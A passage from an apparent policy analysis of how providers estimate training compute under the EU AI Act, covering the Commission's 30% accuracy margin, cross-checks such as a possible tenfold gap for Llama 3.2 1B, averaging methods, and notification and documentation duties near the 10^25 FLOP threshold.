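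A factor of 1.4 is close to the limit of what the Commission allows. Suppose the two estimates are 1 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the lower one is correct, a provider that reports the higher one is off by 29% of its reported figure, which is within the 30% limit. If the higher one is correct, a provider that reports the lower one is off by 40% of its reported figure, which is over the limit.

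The ratios also vary a lot around their average. Erben and colleagues appear to have divided the higher estimate in each pair by the lower one, so no ratio can be below 1. An average of only 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 would then mean that a few pairs were much further apart than the rest. For example, 21 pairs that differed by a factor of 1.2 and two that differed by a factor of 3.6 would produce about the same average and standard deviation. In that case, 21 of the 23 pairs would agree to within 30%, but other combinations with the same average would give a different count.

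Erben and colleagues also report an R² of 0.897. R² measures how well a line drawn through the data predicts one estimate from the other, and 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² doesn't show that the estimates agree to within 30%. If every hardware-based estimate were exactly twice the architecture-based one, R² would be 1, but every pair would differ by more than 30%.

R² also depends on how much the models differ in compute. The compute of AI models varies by many orders of magnitude, so even a poor estimate is usually enough to tell a large model from a small one. Suppose the 23 models typically differed from their average by a factor of ten, and Erben and colleagues fitted the line to logarithms, as researchers usually do with such data. With an R² of 0.897, the estimates would then typically differ from the line by a factor of about 2.1.

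Agreement may be worse when some inputs are missing. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 study, which two of them co-wrote, that compared the methods even where the researchers had to guess some of the information. The results typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. If two estimates differ by a factor of two, no single figure is within 30% of both, because the estimates can differ by a factor of at most 1.86 for such a figure to exist.

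Outsiders made all of these estimates, using what developers chose to publish. A provider has its own logs and knows how many tokens it used, so it should be able to estimate more accurately. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is so expensive. But they also note that developers rarely report training compute and, when they do, often don't explain how they estimated it. There is therefore little public evidence about how accurate providers' own estimates are. The 23 models may not be typical either, because only models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods were included.

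### The Commission's cross-check

The two estimates in the European Commission's own cross-check, from the April 2025 draft, agreed more closely. For a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the Commission estimated 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware.

However, the Commission didn't have a record of the hours for the whole run. The model's documentation gave 3,456 hours on A100 chips for 300 billion tokens, a tenth of the training data. The Commission multiplied this by ten and rounded it to 35,000 hours, which assumes that the chips ran at the same speed throughout. The 56% utilisation also came from the documentation.

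At 300 billion tokens in 3,456 chip-hours, each chip processed about 24,000 tokens per second. A model of this size needs 6.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so each chip performed about 1.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 53% of the peak speed that the Commission assumed. The cross-check therefore compares 53% with the developer's utilisation figure of 56%. If the developer calculated that figure from tokens per second, as engineers usually do, both estimates relied on the same measurement and could hardly have disagreed.

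In the final guidelines, the European Commission dropped this model and one other, kept the draft's remaining two examples, and added six. It estimated each of the eight with only one method.

### A tenfold gap in Model H

One example in the final annex, Model H, allows a more revealing test. It is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the European Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest of the eight examples. The Commission doesn't name the model or give the number of training tokens.

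Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. This is an inference based on Meta's model card (a page of documentation), *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which lists the same model size and the same 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Meta gives the exact number of parameters as 1.23 billion and says that it trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens. The shortcut then gives:

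6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's estimate. The methods would agree only if the chips had reached about 5% utilisation, far below the typical range of 20% to 60%. The Commission used its eight examples to justify its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. With the shortcut's estimate, Model H would move from the top of that list to the bottom, below the threshold.

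There are several possible explanations:

- **Attention.** The shortcut leaves out attention, which takes a larger share of the work in small models. But if Meta used the same mix of short and long texts as for Llama 3.1 405B, attention probably didn't even double the total.
- **Fine-tuning.** Meta's token count covers only pre-training, while the hours may include the later rounds of fine-tuning.
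- **Teacher models.** Meta trained the model partly to match the outputs of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running both takes about 1.56 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 21 times as much as training the small model on it.
- **Idle time.** The chips may have spent much of the 370,000 hours waiting for data or for one another.

Running the teachers could easily account for the whole gap. If Meta ran both on 3.7 trillion of the 9 trillion tokens, that would have taken about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But Meta lists the time spent generating the teachers' outputs in a separate column, as a total of 86,000 hours with no figures for individual models. At 50% utilisation, that would be enough to run both teachers on only about a trillion tokens. If Meta ran them on many more, the training hours must include some of that work.

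Meta's figures for a sister model, Llama 3.2 3B, offer another clue. It has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as the 1B model, and Meta gives the same maximum number of tokens for both. Yet it took 460,000 hours to train, only 24% more than the 1B model. If the hours for each model consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to its number of parameters, the fixed part is about 314,000 hours, which leaves 56,000 for training the 1B model itself. That implies a utilisation of 33%, which is quite normal.

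The pattern suggests that most of the time went on something that didn't depend on the size of the model being trained, such as running the same two teachers or waiting for data. But two models aren't enough to establish this, and Meta may have used different amounts of data for them.

If the chips were also running teacher models, the Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP could be roughly right for all the computation they did. But it may not be the right figure to compare with the 10^23 threshold, because the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates towards that threshold, and it doesn't say whether this includes running a teacher. If the chips were mostly waiting, the estimate is much too high.

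### Runs with published chip-hours

Some developers have recently published enough about larger or better-documented runs to check an assumption of 50% utilisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model with 70 billion parameters, developed mainly by two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took around 6 million GPU-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), a paper on the supercomputer used for the training, puts the figure at over 6 million.

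The second run is much smaller. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens in about 250,000 A100-hours. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, which is slightly older. The table's figures for Apertus and DeepSeek-V3 rest on the assumption that the chips had the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, while those for EngGPT2 use the developers' figure of 312 trillion FLOP/second.

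| Model | Chip-hours | 6 × active parameters × tokens | Implied utilisation | Hardware-based estimate at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 29% | 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 million | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 16% | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The implied utilisation is the figure that makes the two methods agree, so it isn't evidence that they do. But it shows how far off an outsider's estimate could be if it assumed 50% utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3, that estimate would be right at the edge of the 30% margin. For Apertus, it would be 1.7 times the shortcut's estimate and above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For EngGPT2, it would be three times the shortcut's estimate.

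A speed measurement from a newer version of Apertus also supports this. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that one stage of training processed 5,474 tokens per second on each GPU. This must refer to the version with 8 billion parameters, because the 70-billion-parameter version would have needed more than twice the GPU's peak speed. For the smaller version, the measured speed works out at 27% utilisation.

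#### What the developers estimated themselves

EngGPT2 is the most useful of these cases because its developers made a hardware-based estimate specifically for the AI Act and published the steps. They measured utilisation separately for each phase:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP |
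| Mid-training (on smaller, better datasets) | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low utilisation in post-training to the work itself, which includes generating text and frequent pauses while the chips wait for one another. But pre-training accounts for almost all of the total, so using 21% utilisation for all 253,000 hours would have raised their estimate by only about 4%.

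Their total is 27% above the shortcut's 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the two methods narrowly agree to within 30%. Much of the gap comes from rounding the number of active parameters to 3 billion. They report that 20.27% of the model's 16 billion parameters are active, which is about 3.2 billion. With that figure, the shortcut gives 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP and the gap narrows to about 17%. Attention could explain some of the remaining gap.

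Apertus's developers estimated 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% more than the shortcut gives. They warn that their figure of 6 million GPU-hours is an underestimate because it excludes time lost to failures, slow early performance and loading the model. They estimate that a run with overheads would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

This makes it easy to combine figures that don't belong together. If the training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, utilisation was 32% when calculated over 6 million hours, or 21% over 8.8 million. Combining the 32% with the 8.8 million hours would give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 47% too high and almost at the systemic-risk threshold, even though each figure is reasonable on its own.

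### Reporting both estimates, or their average

Erben and colleagues preferred hardware figures, but they wanted providers to report estimates by both methods and the regulator to compare an average of the two with the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates) in the main text of their study, but the harmonic mean in the annex, where they draft guidance for providers. They don't explain the difference.

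The choice can matter near the threshold. Suppose a provider's two estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Type of average | Calculation (in units of 10^24) | Result | Largest ratio between estimates at which the average is within 30% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 8 × 12 ÷ (8 + 12) | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.60 |
| Geometric mean | √(8 × 12) | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.69 |
| Ordinary mean | (8 + 12) ÷ 2 | 10^25 FLOP | 1.86 |

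The ordinary mean is exactly at the threshold. The presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so it would not apply to the model under any of the three averages. If the higher estimate were 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary mean would be just over the threshold, while the harmonic and geometric means would still be below it.

Erben and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it treats the two estimates evenly. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower one, and the higher one is about 1.18 times the mean. They describe this as reducing the difference between the methods to about 20%. But averaging reduces the error only if the true value lies between the two estimates or close to one of them. If both estimates omit the same phase of training, the average omits it too.

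The ordinary mean is the better choice for the Commission's rule because it stays within 30% of both estimates for the widest range of gaps. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate, so it falls outside the margin at a smaller gap if the higher estimate is right.

The European Commission did not adopt the preference for hardware figures or the requirement to use both methods, and it gives no reason. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that requiring both would have meant more work for providers. It would also add little where a provider calculates its utilisation from tokens per second. But if Model H is indeed Llama 3.2 1B, a second estimate, made by multiplying the parameters and tokens on the model card, would have revealed the tenfold gap.

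Averaging the two estimates, 6.6 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, wouldn't have solved the problem. The harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, the geometric mean 2.1 × 10^23 and the ordinary mean 3.6 × 10^23, and none of these is within 30% of either estimate. With a gap that large, a provider has to find out what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

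## How much latitude does the margin leave near 10^25 FLOP?

An error of 30% doesn't affect how the Act classifies a model trained with 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Close to 10^25 FLOP, it can determine whether the provider has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. The table applies the margin to five possible estimates. Its last column assumes that the provider's errors follow a bell curve and that 95% of them are within the margin.

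| Reported estimate (10^24 FLOP) | True values within the margin (10^24 FLOP) | Must the provider notify? | Chance that the true value is above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 4.9 to 9.1 | No | Under 1% |
| 7.7 | 5.4 to 10.0 | No | 2% |
| 9.5 | 6.7 to 12.4 | No | 36% |
| 10.5 | 7.4 to 13.7 | Yes | 62% |
| 14.3 | 10.0 to 18.6 | Yes | 98% |

An estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24 FLOP can satisfy the Commission's accuracy rule without settling whether the model is above or below the threshold. The top of the range just reaches the threshold at the lower figure, and the bottom does at the higher one. On the table's assumption, the chance that the model and its estimate are on opposite sides of the threshold is above 10% only for estimates between about 8.4 × 10^24 and 12.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

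A provider whose model took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore estimate the compute in good faith at 10^25, and the presumption applies only above that figure. (The Commission tells providers to notify when their estimate "meets" the threshold, but Article 51(2) requires more than 10^25.) A provider whose model took exactly 10^25 FLOP can also estimate the compute at up to 1.43 × 10^25, and would then notify the Commission about a model that isn't over the threshold.

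### Notification depends on the estimate, not its range

The European Commission tells providers to estimate their cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A provider with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify, even though its margin of error extends up to 1.24 × 10^25. Tying the duty to the top of the margin would lower the effective threshold for estimates to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while tying it to the bottom would raise it to 1.43 × 10^25.

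The Commission asks only for monitoring when a provider's estimate is below the threshold. Another passage in the guidelines suggests more caution, saying that a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The provider at 9.5 × 10^24 has a better than one in three chance of being over, and some people would call that reasonably likely. But the Commission's separate instructions for estimates above and below the threshold are a clearer guide to what it expects.

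Monitoring covers both the compute already used and the compute still to come. Suppose a provider plans 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24. Halfway through the pre-training tokens, it finds from its chip records that it has used 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the expected 4.25 × 10^24. At that rate, pre-training will take 9.4 × 10^24 and the total will be 1.04 × 10^25.

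The provider has used less than half of 10^25 FLOP so far, but it now knows that it will cross the threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It could also cut 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP from the rest of the run and stay at the threshold.

### Does the margin raise the threshold?

Article 51(2) applies to the computation actually used for training, though the Commission tells providers to act on estimates that may be almost a quarter too low. A model that took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold whatever its provider estimated. The guidelines can't change this, because they aren't binding and because Article 51(3) requires a delegated act to amend the threshold, and the European Parliament and the Council can block such an act.

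Suppose a provider carefully estimates its model's training compute at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, doesn't notify the Commission, and releases the model. A year later, better records show that training took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The original estimate was within the margin, because the true value is 21% above it. What the provider has to do now depends on how one reads the margin.

On one reading, the margin only excuses honest error, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The model has been over the threshold since its training compute passed that figure. The provider isn't to blame for not having known, but it has to notify the Commission now that it does.

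On the other reading, the margin in effect raises the threshold. The Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%, so a model trained with up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP stays out of the systemic-risk class if its provider estimated no more than 10^25, and the provider in the example doesn't have to do anything.

Most of the wording favours tolerance:

- The Commission says that the margin exists because precise estimates are hard to obtain. Once a provider has a better figure, that reason no longer applies to it.
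- The purpose of monitoring is that providers know if and when "the cumulative amount of training compute" meets the threshold. The Commission wouldn't need this if an acceptable first estimate settled the matter.
- A provider with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must notify. If the threshold had really moved to 1.3 × 10^25, it wouldn't have to.
- When the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the moment someone noticed.

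One good argument for the higher threshold is that the figures a provider gets from monitoring are also estimates, and the Commission doesn't reduce the margin when training ends. On a literal reading, the provider in the example could keep reporting 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP after seeing the better records, because that figure is still accurate to within 30%.

This argument works only if "best judgement" is a test of accuracy alone, so that a provider may report a figure it no longer believes. It also conflicts with Article 52(1) of the Act, which requires notification within two weeks once the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider whose records show 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP knows that its model has met the condition, and a non-binding annex can't release it from a duty in the Act.

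The margin is better read as a tolerance, but a provider whose honest estimate is too low could then be in breach without any way of telling. Under Article 52(1), the two weeks can start when the model meets the condition, even if the provider doesn't know. The most sensible way to reconcile the Act with the annex is to treat the margin as a sign that the Commission won't penalise such a provider. The Commission hasn't promised this, though a provider that followed the annex would have a strong argument against a fine.

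Published legal commentary has done little to settle the question. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, presents the 30% margin as a condition the estimation method must satisfy and gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP without adjustment. That fits the tolerance reading, but the summary doesn't discuss models near the threshold.

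In practice, the two readings differ only once better information turns up. A provider whose only estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has no reason to notify under either. The difference matters to a provider that learns its estimate was wrong, or that avoids finding out. Such a provider has had more to lose since the Commission gained the power to impose fines, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

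Estimates that are too high raise a smaller problem. Suppose a provider estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies, and later finds that training took only 9 × 10^24. The presumption never applied to its model. But the procedure for contesting a classification concerns the model's capabilities and risks, and the Commission describes no separate way to withdraw a notification based on an overestimate. The provider would presumably have to send the AI Office its new figures and ask to withdraw the notification.

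### One estimate below the threshold and one above

A provider that uses both methods may get one estimate below the threshold and one above it. Suppose its architecture-based estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its hardware-based estimate is 1.1 × 10^25. Each is within 30% of the other, so the provider could report either and be accurate enough whichever was right. Both estimates are also within 30% of any true value from about 8.5 × 10^24 to 12.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

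If this provider had made only the architecture-based estimate, it would have reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP and never learnt of the conflict. But once it has the other estimate, its best judgement has to take account of both, and it can't choose 9 × 10^24 just because that figure is more convenient.

Averaging also doesn't show whether training compute exceeds the threshold, because any of the usual averages would be between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which is too close to the threshold to rely on.

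It is better to look for the cause of the gap. The 6 × P × D shortcut leaves out attention and the generation of answers in reinforcement learning, while chip records may include testing, which doesn't count. Correcting for these can bring the estimates together on either side of the threshold, as two hypothetical sets of corrections show:

| Step (10^24 FLOP) | Short texts, much testing | Longer texts, less testing |
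|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based estimate | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Add attention | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Add generated answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected architecture-based estimate | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Hardware-based estimate | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Subtract testing | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Corrected hardware-based estimate | 9.9 | 10.4 |

If the provider can't find the cause and has no reason to trust one estimate over the other, it should probably notify, because the chance that the model is over the threshold is then about even. It would be hard to argue that an even chance isn't "reasonably likely".

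Notifying unnecessarily also has milder consequences than wrongly failing to notify. A provider that notifies unnecessarily can argue in the same notification that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold when it assesses such arguments, so an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP helps the provider's case. A provider that wrongly fails to notify has been breaking the rules since its model crossed the threshold.

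But a provider that notifies has to carry out the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and a provider of an open-source model loses its exemptions in the meantime. A small company may find this a lot to take on when it has only an even chance of being over the threshold. It can ask the AI Office first, since the Commission encourages informal cooperation during training. If it hasn't started training, it can also cut the planned run by a tenth, which brings the two estimates down to 8.1 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

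### How many models are this close?

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP gives some idea of how many providers the margin affects. In mid-2025 it contained 33 models, 25 of them with a numerical estimate. Six of the 25 were between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other 19 at 1.6 × 10^25 or more. Epoch AI also puts Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B below the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^24, so seven models fall in the band where the margin could matter.

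| Model | Estimate | How Epoch AI obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Treated as known when testing another method |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted upwards |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and size of the dataset |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Training cost and the rental price of GPUs |
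| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and size of the dataset |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and size of the dataset |

The true number is probably higher. Epoch AI says two more models, Yi Lightning and the video generator Meta Movie Gen, were trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't give exact figures. It also found 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out, some because the uncertainty in its estimates extended past 10^25 and others because their developers had published too little about them.

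All six models listed at or above 10^25 FLOP could be at or below it if Epoch AI's estimates were off by 30%. The estimate for Inflection-2.5 reaches 10^25 only because of one assumption. The model's developer said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Because Inflection-2.5 performs better than Inflection-2, Epoch AI assumed that it had taken at least as much compute and raised the figure to 10^25.

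Outsiders' estimates can be even less accurate when they have to infer compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and almost twice the known figure, which is below it.

The list is more than a year old, and it doesn't show how many models the Commission has to deal with. Several of the seven come from Chinese or Saudi developers, which may not offer them in the EU. All of them came out before August 2025, so any on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply.

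*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, and 81 above 10^26. That leaves about 84 between 10^25 and 10^26. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 13 of them will be between 1.0 and 1.43 × 10^25. If models are equally common just below the threshold, another ten or so will be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

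This calculation is rough. Epoch AI warns in a separate forecast that such counts tend to be too low for models well behind the most advanced ones, because developers are less likely to document these models publicly and the models are less likely to meet Epoch AI's criteria for inclusion. Still, the calculation suggests that the margin could affect dozens of models by the end of 2028 rather than hundreds.

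#### Two months of growth

For the largest developers, the margin hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 46 times the threshold. Even an estimate 40 times too low would put the model over the threshold.

A developer still below the threshold doesn't gain much time from the margin if its training compute grows at the usual rate. Kumar and Manning put that growth at four to five times a year over the past decade. Going from 1.0 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about two months at five times a year, because 5^(2/12) is about 1.3, and a little over two months at four times a year. The whole band from 7.7 to 14.3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to less than five months of growth at the faster rate.

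That comparison doesn't apply to a developer that wants to stay below the threshold. If it plans every model at an estimated 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin could cover an extra 30% of compute each time, for as long as the threshold doesn't change. Developers with limited budgets may also stay in the band for years without intending to. The estimate for Apertus, the Swiss open model, was 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, so a successor with 1.5 times the compute would be just over 10^25.

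#### Designation as a backstop

The Commission can designate models below the threshold, so a provider can't use a low estimate to keep a very powerful model out of the class indefinitely. A low estimate can still delay the extra duties, which otherwise apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the duties apply only once the provider hears of the decision.

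If the most advanced models take many times 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission will seldom have reason to designate a model that took about 10^25. For the same reason, a provider whose model is slightly over the threshold has a better chance of successfully contesting its classification than in 2023, when Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. As the most advanced models use more compute, an error in estimating compute near the threshold has less effect on safety and more effect on which providers have to do the paperwork.

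### Two errors in the one-third test

The margin leaves more room in the test for companies that modify other companies' models, because that test divides one estimate by another. Suppose a modifier estimates its own training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the original model's at 9 × 10^24. The ratio is exactly a third, so the modifier hasn't become a provider. Each estimate can be wrong by 30%:

| | Modifier's compute | Original model's compute | True ratio |
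|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.18 |
| As estimated | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.33 |
| Highest ratio | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.62 |

The extremes occur only if the two errors are in opposite directions. This is quite possible when the modifier uses its own chip records for one figure and guesses the other from public information. If it uses the same method for both and makes the same mistake, the errors partly or wholly cancel out. Adding the estimates avoids this problem, because if each is accurate to within 30%, so is their total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

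That total matters because the Commission counts the compute behind parameters that a model inherits. If the original took 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is 2.5 × 10^24, and the two together make 10^25. So anyone who modifies a model of between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP heavily enough to become a provider also ends up with a model above the systemic-risk threshold. Once the modification meets the one-third test, the modifier goes from having no provider duties to having all of them, including those for systemic risk.

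Uncertainty about the original model's classification matters even more for modifiers that can't find out or estimate its training compute, because their fallback limit is a third of either 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP, depending on the classification. Suppose training the original model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Its provider could have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 and notified the Commission, or estimated 9.5 × 10^24 and not notified it. Both estimates would have been within the margin.

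If the provider notified, a modifier can train the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens before reaching the limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the provider didn't notify and everyone treats the model as having no systemic risk, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 55 billion tokens. A small difference between two acceptable estimates by the provider can therefore reduce the modifier's limit by a factor of a hundred. The modifier can avoid this by estimating the original model's training compute, because the fallback limits apply only when it has no such estimate.

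## What must a provider record and report?

A provider must notify the European Commission if it estimates that its model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also expects the provider to keep a record of how it reached its estimate, even if the estimate is just below that threshold, such as 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Separately, the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to hold technical documentation that covers computing resources, even when the model's training compute is far below the threshold.

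### The record behind the estimate

In one sentence of its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects providers to document their assumptions, their estimation method and the "associated uncertainties". It doesn't prescribe a format, a level of detail or a retention period, and it doesn't ask providers to send the record to anyone.

The record is most useful to a provider that concludes it is below a threshold, because it won't have sent a notification explaining its reasoning. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and only a record made at the time can show what that judgement was. If a provider estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP before training and later finds that the true figure was 1.15 × 10^25, it can use a dated list of its assumptions to show which one was wrong.

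A good record also states what the provider counts as one operation. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), a paper on small models distilled from the Swiss model Apertus, puts the compute for Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's annex estimates 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Model C, which has the same number of parameters and training tokens. Only the Commission's figure is above the threshold for general-purpose AI models.

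The paper's figures for most models are close to three operations per parameter per token, whereas the Commission counts six. The paper probably counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Either convention can be used to compare models with each other, but comparing a model with the Commission's thresholds requires the Commission's convention.

The same paper shows why a record should list each phase separately. The text gives a total of 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the new family of models, but the entries in the table add up to 4.4 × 10^22, a discrepancy that a reader with only the total couldn't have noticed. The lower total is probably a misprint, because the text also puts the total at less than 12% of the compute for the original 8-billion-parameter model, which fits 4.4 × 10^22 much better.

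### The notification

Article 52(1) of the Act requires a notification to include the information needed to show that the model has met the condition. The European Commission says this should cover two things in particular:

- the estimated compute that triggered the notification, in FLOP and to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made because it lacked precise information

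This list doesn't include the uncertainties, although they belong in the provider's own record. Two providers could therefore send the same figure even if one knows its compute to within 5% and the other only to within 30%. Either can add a range to its description, and a provider that also wants to contest the classification has good reason to do so.

The provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Because the Commission wants an estimate before the large pre-training run, the provider often has to notify it before the model exists. If a provider completes its estimate on 1 March and gets 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it has until 15 March to notify, even if training starts in May. At that stage, it can report only the chips, running time or tokens it expects to use.

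The Commission applied the same two-week deadline when the obligations began on 2 August 2025. Providers that had already trained a model above the threshold, or were training or planning one, had until 16 August if they meant to release it after 2 August.

A company that modifies another company's systemic-risk model may also have to notify the Commission. The compute used for the modification triggers the notification, for example 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on top of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original. The Commission doesn't list the original model's compute among the contents of a notification, but the modifier can hardly show that it used more than a third of that compute without giving the figure.

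The instructions on notification don't mention correcting the figure as training proceeds, with one exception. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, the provider must notify again when any fact behind that decision changes substantially. A large increase in training compute could be such a change.

#### What two significant figures convey

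A reported figure of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP can represent any value from 2.25 to 2.35 × 10^25, so rounding changes the estimate by about 2% at most. That is small compared with the 30% margin around the figure, which runs from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Rounding to one significant figure would lose much more information, because 1 × 10^25 could represent any value from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25.

But the second digit looks more reliable than it is. A reader who compares 2.3 × 10^25 with another provider's 2.6 × 10^25 can't tell which model took more compute, because the figures are within 30% of each other.

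Two figures also fail to show which side of the threshold a model is on if its estimate is very close:

| Unrounded estimate | To two significant figures | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.94 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

A provider should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold, because the Commission's instruction to round applies to the figure in the notification. An estimate of 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold of 10^25, even if it rounds up to that number. But if the estimate could be off by close to 30%, the provider can't be confident that the true figure is below the threshold, so notifying is still safer.

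A provider that estimates 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but the rounded figure it sends doesn't exceed the threshold. The provider can show why it had to notify by including the unrounded estimate in its description of the method.

### Technical documentation

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI, reproduced on the web page *Annex 11*, sets out the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". They include the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. Providers must prepare this documentation for a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP as well as for one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

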